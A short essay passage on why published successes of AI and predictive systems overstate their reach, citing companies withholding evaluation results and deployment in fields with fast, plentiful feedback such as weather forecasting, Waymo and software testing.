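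Companies decide which results outsiders see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Naam praises OpenAI for publishing its agents' success rates and notes that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results are better or worse than the published ones.

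Companies also deploy systems where the models are already good. Weather centres had more than forty years of consistent records before they tried learned models. Waymo began its taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain, and it maps each new area before carrying passengers there. Metaculus writes questions whose answers will be known within months, and programmers had been writing automatic tests for decades before AI agents could use them. In all these fields, people can compare predictions with results quickly and often, which makes a model easier to learn and its success easier to see.

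A high success rate in fields where predictive systems are already in use doesn't show how hard it would be to model a field chosen at random. If a hospital tried a planner, found that it predicted patients' recoveries badly and dropped it without reporting the result, that failure wouldn't be counted.
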